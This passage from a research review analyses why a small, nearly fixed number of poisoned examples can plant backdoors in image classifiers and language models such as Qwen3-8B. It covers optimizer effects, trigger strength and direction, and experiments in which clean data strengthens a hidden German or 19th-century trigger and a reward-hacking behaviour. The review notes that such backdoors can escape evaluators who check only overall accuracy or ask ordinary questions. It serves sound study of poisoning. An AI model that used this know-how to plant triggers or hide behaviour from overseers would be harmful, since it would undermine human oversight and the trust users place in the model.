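Evidence that models learn triggers quickly comes mainly from image classifiers. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) applied nine attacks to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and poisoned 10% of the training images each time. In every case, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of the nine attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It also fell faster when the attack was stronger or the poisoned share was higher.

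Li and colleagues built a defence on this difference. Early in training, their method tries to keep the loss on every example from settling below a set level, but the model learns poisoned examples so fast that their loss tends to fall below it anyway. The method then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trains the model to unlearn them. Removing low-loss examples alone did not work, partly because some attacks succeeded with only 50 or 100 poisoned images and many clean images also reach a low loss later in training.

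In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers with a small extra branch that ran from the input straight to the final layer. Early in training, this branch learned the backdoor better than the main network did, but learned the ordinary task less well. The researchers argue that gradients from the trigger "accumulate constructively" within a batch, while gradients from varied clean images partly cancel out.

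Their measurements support part of this argument. At the start, poisoned images produced gradients of almost equal size in the two branches. Within six epochs, the gradient in the small branch was more than 20 times as large as in the other branch for one simple attack and more than 1,000 times as large for two others, while the ratio for clean images stayed near one. This shows that a simple path through the network can take over the learning of a trigger, but the ratios don't directly measure how much the clean gradients cancel. The small branch also contained an attention module, which the researchers had added to make it pick out triggers faster.

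Both studies used far more poison than the experiments on language models. Ten percent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, so two epochs involve 10,000 uses of a poisoned image. Zhu and colleagues used batches of 128, so about 13 images in each batch were poisoned, and their gradients could add up within a single step. With 50 poisoned examples among 100,000 and batches of 32, only about one batch in 63 contains any poison. The updates from poisoned examples then have to add up across dozens of clean steps, which the image experiments don't test.

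The order of learning also varies. Yang and colleagues' code-writing models became sensitive to triggers late in training, as did the largest models that Souly and colleagues pretrained. A model may need only a few examples to learn a trigger and still learn it late if those examples are rare.

### Whether Adam helps models learn rare examples

The accounting above assumes plain gradient descent, called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when it uses batches. Developers train most large language models with Adam, a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight whose gradients are usually small can still move a long way.

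Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, show why this helps with rare words. In their simplest example, every class of data has its own weight, and a class that makes up a share π of the data contributes a share π of the gradient. Under gradient descent, the remaining error after t steps is

(1 − ηπ)^t

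times the original error. With a learning rate of 1, it takes about 690 steps to halve the error on a class with a share of 0.1%, and about 69,000 steps for a class with a share of 0.001%. Sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, uses only the direction of each gradient and ignores its size. The factor π then drops out, and both classes improve at the same speed.

The same difference appeared in real networks. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with SGD, it made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on all of them. Their experiment with handwritten digits is closer to a backdoor. They added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by putting a small barcode for each class in the corner of ordinary digit images. Adam learned these classes, but gradient descent learned almost nothing about them. The experiment measured only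 the loss on the training images, so it doesn't show whether the network would have recognised the barcodes on new images.

In a simplified problem, a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough even with plain gradient descent, so Adam isn't necessarily the reason. Kunstner and colleagues prove that under gradient descent in this problem, the loss on a class falls in proportion to 1/(πt), where π is the class's share of the data and t is training time. In one pass through N examples with batch size B, t is proportional to N/B. If k poisoned examples form their own class, π is k/N, so πt is proportional to k/B. The loss on the poisoned examples then depends on their number and the batch size, but not on the size of the dataset.

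For sign descent, the loss provably falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on π, the rare class's share of the data. The proof assumes that every step uses all the data, so the rare class contributes to every gradient. Under that assumption, adding clean data would help the attacker, because training would last longer and the smaller share of poison wouldn't slow learning. In practice, most batches would contain no poison.

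Adam's response to rare poisoned batches depends on the gradients a weight receives between them. Some weights might receive a gradient only when the trigger is present. The figures below are for such a weight, with Adam's running average of squared gradients covering about 1,000 steps, a common choice. If a poisoned example arrives at every step, each one moves the weight by about one learning rate. If one arrives every 63 steps, the average shrinks between examples, and each one moves the weight by about eight learning rates. With very long gaps, the figure levels off at about 32. Adam would therefore move such a weight further per poisoned example as the proportion of poisoned data falls.

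The opposite happens if clean examples push slightly against the backdoor on the same weight. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, studied this in the part of a language model that sets each token's probability. When a rare token appears, it produces one large upward gradient, which inflates the running average and so reduces its own effect. In the long gap that follows, the average shrinks, and the small downward gradients from other tokens have a growing effect. In Kar's simplest model, where tokens arrive at regular intervals, a token that appears once per memory length of the running average ends up with 77% of its correct probability, and a token ten times as rare ends up with about 3%. When tokens arrived at random intervals, the bias for very rare tokens was even larger. SGD did not have this bias.

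Kar's result concerns a token's overall frequency, so it doesn't apply directly to a German answer after a trigger. It does mean that Adam can help or hurt a rare backdoor, depending on whether clean data also updates the relevant weights. Most of a network's weights are used for many purposes, and clean gradients largely determine Adam's running average for those weights. Adam then scales a poisoned example's gradient by a factor that depends little on how rare the poison is.

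Other work supports treating Adam as a kind of sign descent, but it also limits the argument. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) found that sign descent with momentum (which averages recent gradients) closed 96% of the performance gap between SGD and Adam in a language model with 160 million parameters. But *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that this gap shrank in a model of that size as batches got smaller, so Adam may matter less in fine-tuning with batches of 32 or one. Kunstner and colleagues add that gradient descent isn't slow on rare classes when the examples are nearly orthogonal, because it then learns each one independently. If a trigger is nearly orthogonal to clean data, as the previous explanation assumes, Adam would have little advantage in learning it.

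Adam may even make a model less likely to rely on a trigger. According to *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained with SGD tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, while networks trained with Adam make more use of other predictive features. One test used handwritten digits with a coloured patch, similar to an image trigger, that usually matched the label. Networks trained with Adam did better than those trained with SGD when the researchers reversed the relationship between patch and label. In a backdoor, however, the trigger is usually the only feature that predicts the attacker's answer, so there may be no other feature for a network trained with Adam to use.

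There seems to be no published test of whether the fixed number of poisoned examples depends on the optimizer in an ordinary language-model backdoor. The closest test is in *Homeopathic Learning*, where the hidden German trait never appeared with SGD, but those runs may have trained too little. Zhu and colleagues trained all their undefended image classifiers with SGD, and ten attacks that poisoned 10% of the data still had an average success rate of 93% on CIFAR-10, so backdoors don't require Adam at that poisoning rate. A direct test would fine-tune the same language model on 1,000 and on 100,000 examples with SGD and with Adam, tuning the optimizers so that both learn the clean task equally well. If the required number of poisoned examples stayed the same at both sizes with SGD too, Adam would not be needed to explain why the number is fixed.

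## The explanation that networks which learn features detect weaker triggers

Adding up updates assumes that the model can already detect the trigger. But training can also change what a network detects, because it adjusts the network's internal features, which researchers call feature learning, as well as each feature's weight in the output. In the lazy regime, the features stay almost as they were at the start and training only reweights them. A network that learns features might develop a detector for a trigger that is too faint or too rare for a lazy network to pick up. That could help explain why a small number of poisoned examples still works when mixed with much more clean data.

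In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) turned this idea into a model simple enough to solve exactly. They present it as a mechanism for the nearly constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found was needed.

### A small model of poisoned data

The clean data has two equally common classes, positive and negative. Each example is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each example is its class average plus Gaussian noise. The average is μ for the positive class and −μ for the negative class.

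The attacker takes a fraction π of the positive examples, adds the same pattern to each, and relabels them as negative. The pattern is αv, where v is a direction of length 1 and α is the trigger's strength. If v were the shape of a patch on an image, α would be how strongly the patch stands out. The training data then consists of three clouds, which together make up a poisoned Gaussian mixture:

| Cloud | Part of the data | Centre | Label |
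| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean positive | (1 − π)/2 | μ | Positive |
| Clean negative | 1/2 | −μ | Negative |
| Poisoned | π/2 | μ + αv | Negative |

In these formulas, π is the fraction of the positive class that is poisoned. It is twice the poisoned fraction of the whole dataset, so π is 1% when 50 of 10,000 examples are poisoned.

The classifier is a single artificial neuron that gives each input x a score:

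f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

The model classifies an input as positive if its score is above zero and negative if it is below. The first term and the constant c form an ordinary linear classifier. The middle term squares the input's distance along a direction u and multiplies the result by a weight β, so it mostly affects inputs that lie unusually far out. Training chooses w, β and c to minimize the average squared difference between the score and the label (+1 or −1).

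Seddik and Seddik compare a linear regime, where β is zero and the model has no squared feature, with a feature-learning regime, where u is the direction that best detects the trigger. A lazy version of the neuron, whose squared feature has a random, frozen direction, behaves almost like the linear model because random directions in many dimensions barely overlap with the trigger.

### Why squaring helps

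The argument uses only one coordinate, t, which is an input's position along the trigger's direction in units of the clean data's noise. t has mean 0 and variance 1 among clean examples, and mean A among poisoned examples, where A is the trigger's strength in the same units. (If the noise in the trigger's direction is independent of the rest of the noise and has standard deviation σ, A is α/σ.) Suppose also that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, so t doesn't help the model classify clean examples.

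A linear model can detect the poison only through the shift in the average of t. A fraction π of the positive class has shifted by A, so least-squares training gives t a weight proportional to πA. At test time, the trigger moves an input by A, and the push towards the attacker's class is the weight times the movement:

πA × A = πA²

The squared feature, t², has an average of 1 among clean examples and 1 + A² among poisoned ones. Its weight is therefore proportional to πA². A triggered test input has a t² of roughly A², so the push is proportional to

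πA² × A² = πA⁴

For a given dataset, A is proportional to α. Keeping the attack equally successful as π falls means keeping πα² constant in the linear case and πα⁴ constant with feature learning. The required strength is therefore

α ∝ π^(−1/2) for the linear model

α ∝ π^(−1/4) with feature learning.

If the share of poisoned examples falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times stronger for the linear model but only 3.2 times stronger for the model with the learned feature.

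The advantage depends on how far the trigger stands out from the noise. When poison is rare, the squared feature's push is A²/2 times the linear feature's, where A is the trigger's size in standard deviations of the noise. The squared feature's push is therefore eight times as large for a trigger of four standard deviations, but only half as large for a trigger of one.

Neither push grows forever. When π is small, the pushes reach these fractions of their common maximum:

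linear: π / (π + 2/A²)

feature learning: π / (π + 4/A⁴)

These have the same form as the one-weight example in the case for the share, except that the clean data now limits the weight, because a model that relies on t also adds the noise in t to its answers on clean inputs. With a trigger of ten standard deviations, the linear model reaches half of the maximum at a π of 2%, and the feature learner reaches it at 0.04%.

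The maximum push is the same in both regimes and is not quite enough to guarantee success. If the best possible classifier of the clean data is right 93.3% of the time, the ASR can't exceed about 98.5% for small π, however strong the trigger is. A learned feature lets the attacker approach this ceiling with a weaker trigger.

### Why clean accuracy hardly changes

In both regimes, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π². The poison moves the boundary between the classes by an amount proportional to π, which makes the model worse on one class and better on the other. When the classes are equally common, these two changes cancel in the average.

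When π is 1%, for example, the shift lowers accuracy on the positive class from 93.3% to about 93.0% and raises accuracy on the negative class from 93.3% to about 93.6%. Average accuracy falls by less than 0.01 percentage points. A tester who checks only overall accuracy would miss the shift, but one with a very large test set could in principle detect it by checking each class separately.

The absence of a change of order π also shows that the backdoor barely changes the model's behavior on other inputs. Without poison, β is exactly zero. Rare poison makes the model use the squared feature, but this has little effect on clean inputs because they seldom lie far enough along the trigger's direction.

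### Tests on four datasets

Seddik and Seddik tested the formulas on synthetic data and on two classes from each of three image datasets: handwritten threes and eights from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For the main comparison, they trained on 10,000 artificial examples rather than the images themselves. They drew these examples from Gaussian distributions that matched the measured average and variation of each class.

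For values of π from 1% to 36%, they searched for the weakest trigger that gave an ASR of 60% or 90%. On all four datasets, the required strength grew roughly as π^(−1/2) for the linear model and π^(−1/4) for the quadratic neuron. They also report results at fixed strengths. With π at 1%, these were:

| Dataset | α | ASR, feature learning | ASR, linear | Clean accuracy, feature learning | Clean accuracy, linear |
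| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 1 | 8% | 8% | 93% | 93% |
| Synthetic | 5 | 70% | 33% | 93% | 93% |
| MNIST | 1 | 97% | 15% | 97% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 95% | 7% | 97% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 53% | 33% | 71% | 66% |

The learned feature may not account for all of the most striking gap, 97% against 15% on MNIST. According to the theory, the two regimes should have the same clean accuracy, yet on MNIST the linear model was 12 points worse, so the models differed in more than their ability to detect the trigger. The synthetic data gives a fairer comparison because clean accuracy was equal. There, the learned feature made no difference at a strength of 1 but roughly doubled the ASR at a strength of 5.

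A separate experiment used an ordinary neural network, trained once with frozen features and once with features that could change. At every share of poisoned examples tested, a weaker trigger was enough to backdoor the version that learned features. This supports the central claim that feature learning makes backdoors easier to create, but not for poison as rare as in language-model pretraining, because the shares tested were thousands of times higher.

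The theory also fixes u in advance. To check whether training would find a similar direction, Seddik and Seddik let an optimizer adjust u along with everything else. The learned direction had 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger when the trigger's strength was four standard deviations, and 64% when it was 16. In both cases, the ASR was within three percentage points of the best achievable. Partial overlap is enough for the squared feature to outweigh the linear one once it exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of the maximum, which is 32% for a π of 1% and 10% for a π of 0.01%. But the experiment used a π of 10%. Finding the right direction could be much harder when only one example in a million has the trigger, and the theory does not model how training finds it.

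### A lower cost, but still a share

The formulas only partly support Seddik and Seddik's description of their result as the theoretical counterpart of the constant count. If k stays fixed while the dataset grows twentyfold, about as much as the clean data grew across the main pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, π falls by a factor of 20. A linear model then needs a trigger 4.5 times stronger. Feature learning reduces the effect of this dilution, but the trigger still has to be 2.1 times stronger.

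The trigger did not get stronger as the data grew in those pretraining runs. If α is fixed, both formulas require a particular value of π, which is the share hypothesis with a lower threshold for models that learn features.

The exact formulas show what this would look like. Suppose that the best clean accuracy is 93.3%, that the trigger has a strength of ten standard deviations, and that there are always 50 poisoned examples. (Even with no poison, the model misclassifies about 7% of triggered inputs.)

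| Total examples (N) | π | Predicted ASR, linear | Predicted ASR, feature learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1% | 40% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 7% | 23% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001% | 7% | 8% |

As with slow forgetting, tests on only the two smaller datasets would suggest that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, because the feature learner's ASR is close to its maximum there and adding clean data lowers it only slightly. Two more tenfold increases in clean data would remove almost the whole effect. A stronger trigger would keep the ASR nearly constant over a wider range of dataset sizes, and a sufficiently strong one could keep it high across any finite range.

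However, even a long flat stretch cannot explain the whole pattern. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama runs gives an ASR of about 19% for 10 poisoned examples among 1,000, and about 86% for 50 among 100,000. The share of poison is 20 times lower in the second dataset, but the attack succeeds far more often. If only the share and the trigger's strength mattered, the attack would succeed at least as often at the higher share.

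The theory can't reproduce this because it doesn't include the number of poisoned examples, k. It averages over an unlimited supply of data, so 10 poisoned examples in 1,000 and 1,000 in 100,000 are the same case. It also finds only the point where the loss is lowest, so it leaves out the number of updates towards the backdoor, which depends on k in a single pass through the data.

It is also unclear what α would be for a language model. A trigger phrase is either in the text or not, so an attacker can't strengthen it the way they can brighten a patch. The closest equivalent may be how distinctly the phrase shows up in the network's internal features, which could vary between models. If the phrase were more distinct in larger models, that could offset some of the dilution in pretraining. It could not explain the fine-tuning results, because the model and the trigger stayed the same in those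 experiments.

### The direction of the trigger

The noise in the trigger's direction can matter more than whether the model learns features. Since A is the trigger's strength divided by the noise, a trigger is easiest to plant where clean data varies least. This follows from Seddik and Seddik's formula, although they write as if triggers were easier to plant along directions in which the data varies a lot. In their image tests, they placed the trigger along the direction with the most variation, which by the formula is the hardest choice for the attacker.

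In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) report results that agree with the formula. They study linear models on a similar mixture, with roughly as many input dimensions as training examples. For models trained with squared loss, they prove that the most damaging direction is the one in which the clean data varies least. In their tests on CIFAR-10, this also held for ResNet-18, a standard image network.

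Flynn and colleagues' main result concerns attackers who can use a stronger trigger in training than at test time. For instance, someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign is limited in how large the sticker can be, but can put any pattern into poisoned training images. The researchers therefore kept the test trigger fixed and varied only the training trigger, whereas in the quadratic-neuron theory both change together. They found that the attack success rate (ASR) rises with the strength of the training trigger, peaks, and then falls.

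Suppose, for example, that the model has to move its score by 1 to fit the poisoned examples. If the training trigger has a strength of 1, a weight of 1 is enough, and a test trigger of 0.5 moves the score by 0.5. If the training trigger has a strength of 10, a weight of only 0.1 is enough, and the same test trigger moves the score by 0.05, because the model has learned to detect a trigger much stronger than the one used at test time. But a very weak training trigger gives the model too little signal to learn from, so the best strength is somewhere in between.

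For squared loss, the model's sensitivity to the trigger is approximately

sensitivity = aα / (b + cα²)

where a, b and c don't depend on α. This is highest when α² = b/c. For small shares, a and c are both roughly proportional to the poisoned share, while b does not depend on it. A hundredfold cut in the share therefore moves the peak to a training trigger about ten times stronger, and the sensitivity at the new peak is only about a tenth as high. In this linear theory, an attacker with a fixed test trigger can't fully make up for dilution by strengthening the training trigger.

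A larger share of poison doesn't always help the attacker. If the training trigger is strong enough, adding poisoned examples lowers the model's sensitivity to the trigger, because the extra examples push the model further toward fitting the strong trigger accurately with a small weight.

The experiments on real images used about 9,600 pictures of airplanes and cars, with 5% of the data poisoned and a small patch in one corner as the trigger. Both a linear classifier and ResNet-18 showed the peak in ASR. Clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger, because poisoned images with a strong trigger are easy to separate from clean ones and interfere less with learning them. The poisoned share never varied, so these experiments don't test dilution.

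This result limits generalisation from "stronger triggers are better". It matters less for the language-model experiments, which used the same phrase in the poisoned text and the test.

### When clean data leaves a direction empty

In the Gaussian theories, clean data varies at least slightly in every direction, including the trigger's. If the variation in that direction shrinks to zero, A becomes infinite for any trigger. The terms 2/A² and 4/A⁴ then vanish, so the share stops mattering in both the linear and feature-learning regimes. A constant count might therefore result more from clean data not varying in the trigger's direction than from feature learning.

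A theorem in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* covers this case and comes much closer to deriving a fixed count. It concerns a learner that always finds the classifier with the fewest training errors, in a setting where some available classifier fits all the clean and poisoned examples perfectly. If the model has spare memorisation capacity for the triggered inputs, a sufficient number of poisoned examples is on the order of

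(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε

ε is the highest rate at which the attack may fail on triggered inputs, and δ is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the failure rate exceed ε. V is the VC dimension, which measures the model's flexibility as the largest number of points that such models can label in every possible way. The formula does not include the number of clean examples, and the theorem holds for any number of them.

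A learner with zero training error has to fit every poisoned example, however rare, so it cannot get ten poisoned examples wrong in order to do slightly better on a million clean ones. The poisoned examples then act as an ordinary training set for one rule, "with the trigger, give the attacker's answer". The number of examples needed to learn a rule depends on the model's flexibility and the accuracy required, not on the amount of unrelated clean data.

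A fixed number of poisoned examples can backdoor a plain linear classifier. If the clean data occupies only s of the d available dimensions, the attacker can use any trigger that points into the remaining ones. When d is large enough compared with s, even a randomly chosen direction works, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the clean data. A linear classifier has no learned features, so feature learning is not necessary for a fixed number of poisoned examples to be enough.

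The capacity condition matters, though. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* also gives an example with no spare capacity, a linear classifier whose clean data fills a solid region around the boundary. All the possible triggered inputs lie inside that region, and changing how the classifier labels any part of it would misclassify some clean inputs. An attacker therefore can't plant a backdoor that meets the paper's conditions.

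The averaged-loss argument assumes that no single set of weights is best for both clean and poisoned data. This assumption holds in the Gaussian mixture, because the clouds overlap and every direction contains noise, but not in the theorem about excess capacity.

Language models probably fall between these extremes. They have a lot of capacity, and a rare phrase may activate combinations of features that ordinary text almost never activates. But text is unpredictable, so no model reaches zero loss on it, and a single pass through the data is too little training to fit every example perfectly.

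The formula also doesn't explain why the count is a few hundred. For a linear classifier with 100 inputs, V is 101. With ε at 10% and δ at 5%, the formula gives about 1,040 examples, before applying an unspecified constant. For neural networks, V generally grows with the number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the formula gives at least billions of examples. This is only an upper bound, but it is millions of times higher than the 250 documents that were enough in practice. It also rises with model size, unlike the number Souly and colleagues needed.

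### Backdoors as strong features

Another view is that a trigger is a feature like any other, except that each example of it has an unusually large effect on the model. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nothing in principle separates a trigger from a natural feature of the data. To demonstrate this, they pasted hats onto some training pictures of cats without changing any labels, and the resulting classifier tended to label any picture with a hat as a cat. Some triggers occur in the data without an attacker. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tennis balls indicate their own class so reliably that adding one to another picture can change the model's answer.

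They define a feature's strength by count. Let g(k) be how well a model does, on average, on a new example with the feature when its training data contained exactly k others. The strength at k is the gain from one more:

strength = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A few more pictures of a rare dog breed help a model recognise that breed much better, while a few more pictures containing grass change very little. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that a trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of examples.

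To measure this, they put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed those images' labels to a single class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The more poisoned images a half contained, the more firmly its model gave the attacker's label to other images with the square. The number of poisoned images did not affect the models' output on clean images. The researchers then checked their assumption in eight settings by testing whether they could identify the poisoned images from the estimated strength of the trigger. In seven settings, they could do so almost perfectly.

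In the eighth, 5% of the images were poisoned, and the strength was close to zero because each half contained enough poisoned images (about 1,250, given CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images) for the model to learn the backdoor fully, so adding more had no effect. When the researchers trained on random 30% subsets instead, with about 750 poisoned images each, the strength was clearly above zero again.

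Although the researchers made that adjustment for another reason, it provides weak evidence that the number of poisoned images matters, not just their share. The average share was 5% in both cases, so if share alone decided success, the backdoor should have levelled off in both. It levelled off only with the larger number of poisoned images. The evidence is weak because the smaller subsets also contained fewer clean images and may have involved less training in total.

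The idea of a strong feature describes a backdoor that needs few examples, but it doesn't derive why so few are enough. Khaddaj and colleagues justify their assumption by pointing out that a model fails on triggered inputs with no poison and succeeds with all of it, so the gain per example must be large somewhere in between. This is true of any successful backdoor, whether it took 50 examples or 5,000. Within each of their settings, the subsets were also all the same size, so a higher count of poisoned examples always came with a higher share. Testing the effect of dilution would require measuring g(k) again with ten times as many clean images and seeing whether the curve moves.

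## The explanation that clean data teaches the model to single out the trigger

Clean data can help create a backdoor, whereas in the explanations so far it either weakens one or has no effect. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a summary of *Homeopathic Learning*, reports that poisoned examples with little effect on their own planted a backdoor once the researchers mixed in clean ones. *Homeopathic Learning* is named after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

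Under the proposed explanation, either the trigger or the kind of request could account for the unwanted behaviour in a poisoned example. In a training set made up only of poison, the two always occur together, so the model can't learn which one matters. Contrasting clean data contains the same kind of request without the trigger or the behaviour, so only the trigger still predicts the behaviour. If a moderate amount of this data is enough for the model to single out the trigger, adding more should change little, and the attacker would need about the same number of poisoned examples in any larger dataset.

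### German answers from lists of numbers

The main experiment uses subliminal learning, the hidden transfer of traits that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described in *Subliminal Learning*. The teacher, Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German, continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and these lists were the poison. The same model without the instruction wrote the clean lists, for users with other names or no name. A filter removed anything that wasn't a plain list of integers, so no training example contained a German word.

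The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, the student, for ten epochs and asked it everyday questions. After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, it never answered in German. After training on the same 5,000 plus 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72% of the time when the question contained the name Michael, and never when the question contained another name or no name.

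Adding clean data also lengthens training, so the researchers trained another student on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for 8,210 steps, the same number as for the large mixture. That student trained on each list about 210 times instead of ten and still gave no German answers. Another student, trained on 100,000 poisoned lists for nearly as many steps, answered in German at most 4% of the time. These controls cover only the two ends of the range, so longer training could still explain part of the rise in between.

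In a second set of runs, the researchers fixed the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was back at 0% when all of them were. The student with 9,000 poisoned lists therefore learned the backdoor, while the student with 30,000 did not, although the second had both a higher count and a higher share. (The exact peak is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new data, the best rate was 46%, at a share of 35%.)

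The German answers depended on the trigger. When the researchers removed the names from all the prompts in nine settings, the German answers disappeared in every one, including some where the rate had been above 90%.

### Bird names, reward hacking and digits

Number lists are an unusual kind of poison because the behaviour isn't visible in them. *Homeopathic Learning* also includes three experiments without hidden signals from a teacher.

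In one, users asked the model to name a bird. The poisoned answers to Michael were obsolete names from an 1838 book, and the clean answers to James or Alice were names from the same book that are still in use. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 600 poisoned examples alone, 8.1% of its answers to Michael's general questions had the tone or opinions of a 19th-century writer. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the figure to 71.9%. The language model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers from a different student model that the judge had counted as 19th-century, and only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona. The rest often contained archaic fragments, which also appeared only for Michael.

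Another experiment used reward hacking, in which a model games how its work is graded. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had introduced inoculation prompting, which requests an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it unasked. Here the poisoned examples paired reward-hacking answers with such a request. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. The researchers then gave the model unrelated questions with the request and counted harmful or hostile answers. After training on 970 poisoned examples, 6.7% of answers were harmful or hostile, not far above the 4.3% before this training. Replacing all but 194 of the poisoned examples with clean ones raised the rate to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary instruction stayed at 4.5%.

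The increase was much smaller than in the other experiments, but every run took the same number of steps, so longer training can't explain it. The trigger was also imprecise, since a similar request that did not mention grading raised the rate to 9.5%, compared with 5.0% in the untrained model.

The simplest experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its training data included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch added, all labelled as 7, and correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When tested on images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch, the network called 9.8% of them a 7. With 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 added to the training data, the figure was 60.5%. With the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 added instead, it was 6.2%, so the extra clean data strengthened the backdoor only when it showed the digits that the attacker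 had poisoned.

The number of steps was fixed here too, so the network trained on each poisoned image about 38 times without the added data and only about eight times with it. Under the explanation based on adding up updates, the poison's total push was about a fifth as large with the added data, but the backdoor was stronger.

On new images of 0 to 4, however, the poison alone was enough to make the network classify patched digits as 7. Without the added clean data, it also classified 83.5% of those digits as 7 when they had no patch. So for the kind of digit the attacker poisoned, the poison created the behaviour and the clean data made it depend on the trigger. In the terms used for chatbots, the clean data raised clean accuracy on these digits and the attack success rate on the others.

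### A regression model

*Homeopathic Learning* explains the effect with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty represents the tendency of a fine-tuned model to stay close to the original. Let T be the part of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task (the kind of request) and G the part it attributes to the trigger, where 1 is the full behaviour. Leaving out random noise, training minimizes

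n_p(1 − T − G)² + (a + q·n_c)T² + cG²

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, where T and G should add up to 1. The second term contains the error on the clean examples, where the task appears without the behaviour. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one.

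The constants *a* and *c* come from the penalty and act like imaginary examples of normal behaviour, with *a* examples containing only the task and *c* containing only the trigger. The researchers assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*. A request to continue a list of numbers, with its special format, is a large feature inside the network, while a name is a small one. The model can therefore attach the behaviour to the task with less change to its weights than it would need for the trigger.

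At the minimum, the slopes in both directions are zero, which gives

n_p(1 − T − G) = (a + q·n_c)T = cG

An ordinary chat question contains no number task, so only G affects the answer. Solving for it gives L, the fraction of the behaviour that the student shows when the trigger appears in ordinary chat:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The paper illustrates this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and clean data of exactly the same kind (q = 1), the formula gives:

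| Clean examples (n_c) | c/n_p | c/(a + q·n_c) | L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 0.3 | 0 | 0.77 |

Without clean data, T is about 0.96, so the model has learned the behaviour almost entirely as part of the number task. An evaluator who asks ordinary questions won't find it there. Adding the 100,000 clean examples lowers T to about 0.01, and the model instead learns most of the behaviour as a response to the trigger.

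Clean data can only remove the last term of the formula. The ceiling that remains is

1 / (1 + c/n_p) = n_p / (n_p + c)

and it depends on the number of poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data. With 5,000 it is 0.77, with 500 it is 0.25, and with 100 it is 0.06. For L to reach 0.5, the attacker needs about 1,760 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, 1,520 among 100,000 and 1,500 among a million. The required number falls slightly at first and then stays flat.

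This ceiling has the same form as k/(k + m), the best prediction for a trigger that appears in k poisoned and m clean examples. Unlike m, c is a pull towards the original model, so it exists even when no clean example contains the trigger. This pull could explain why an attacker needs hundreds of poisoned examples, when one would be enough for a learner that relied only on the evidence.

The line is flat because this model adds the penalty to the total error, so c stays the same as the dataset grows. The one-weight example from the case for the share added the penalty to the average error, which is equivalent to letting c grow in proportion to the dataset, and the attacker then needs a fixed share of the data. Most of the language models in these experiments trained without an explicit penalty, and a longer run gives a model more chance to move away from its starting point, so there's no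 obvious reason for c to grow. But the constant c is assumed here, not derived.

Psychologists have described something similar in animals. In the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, an animal that gets food after a light and a tone together may connect the food mainly with the light. If the light then appears several times without food, that connection weakens, and the connection between the tone and food can grow stronger.

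### How well the regression model fits

The explanation predicts that training without clean data shifts a student's internal activity slightly toward German for every user, while training with clean data produces a large shift for the trigger. To test this, the researchers first measured how the original model's activity changed when they told it to answer in German, a change of size 736. They then compared each student's activity with the original model's. In a student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, questions from Michael moved the activity by 100 in the German direction, and questions from other users moved it by 51. In a student trained on a mixture of poisoned and clean data, Michael's questions moved it by 600, while the change for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction. These results roughly match the prediction, although the main measurement covers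 only two students.

The formula captures the ceiling less exactly. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B gave these results:

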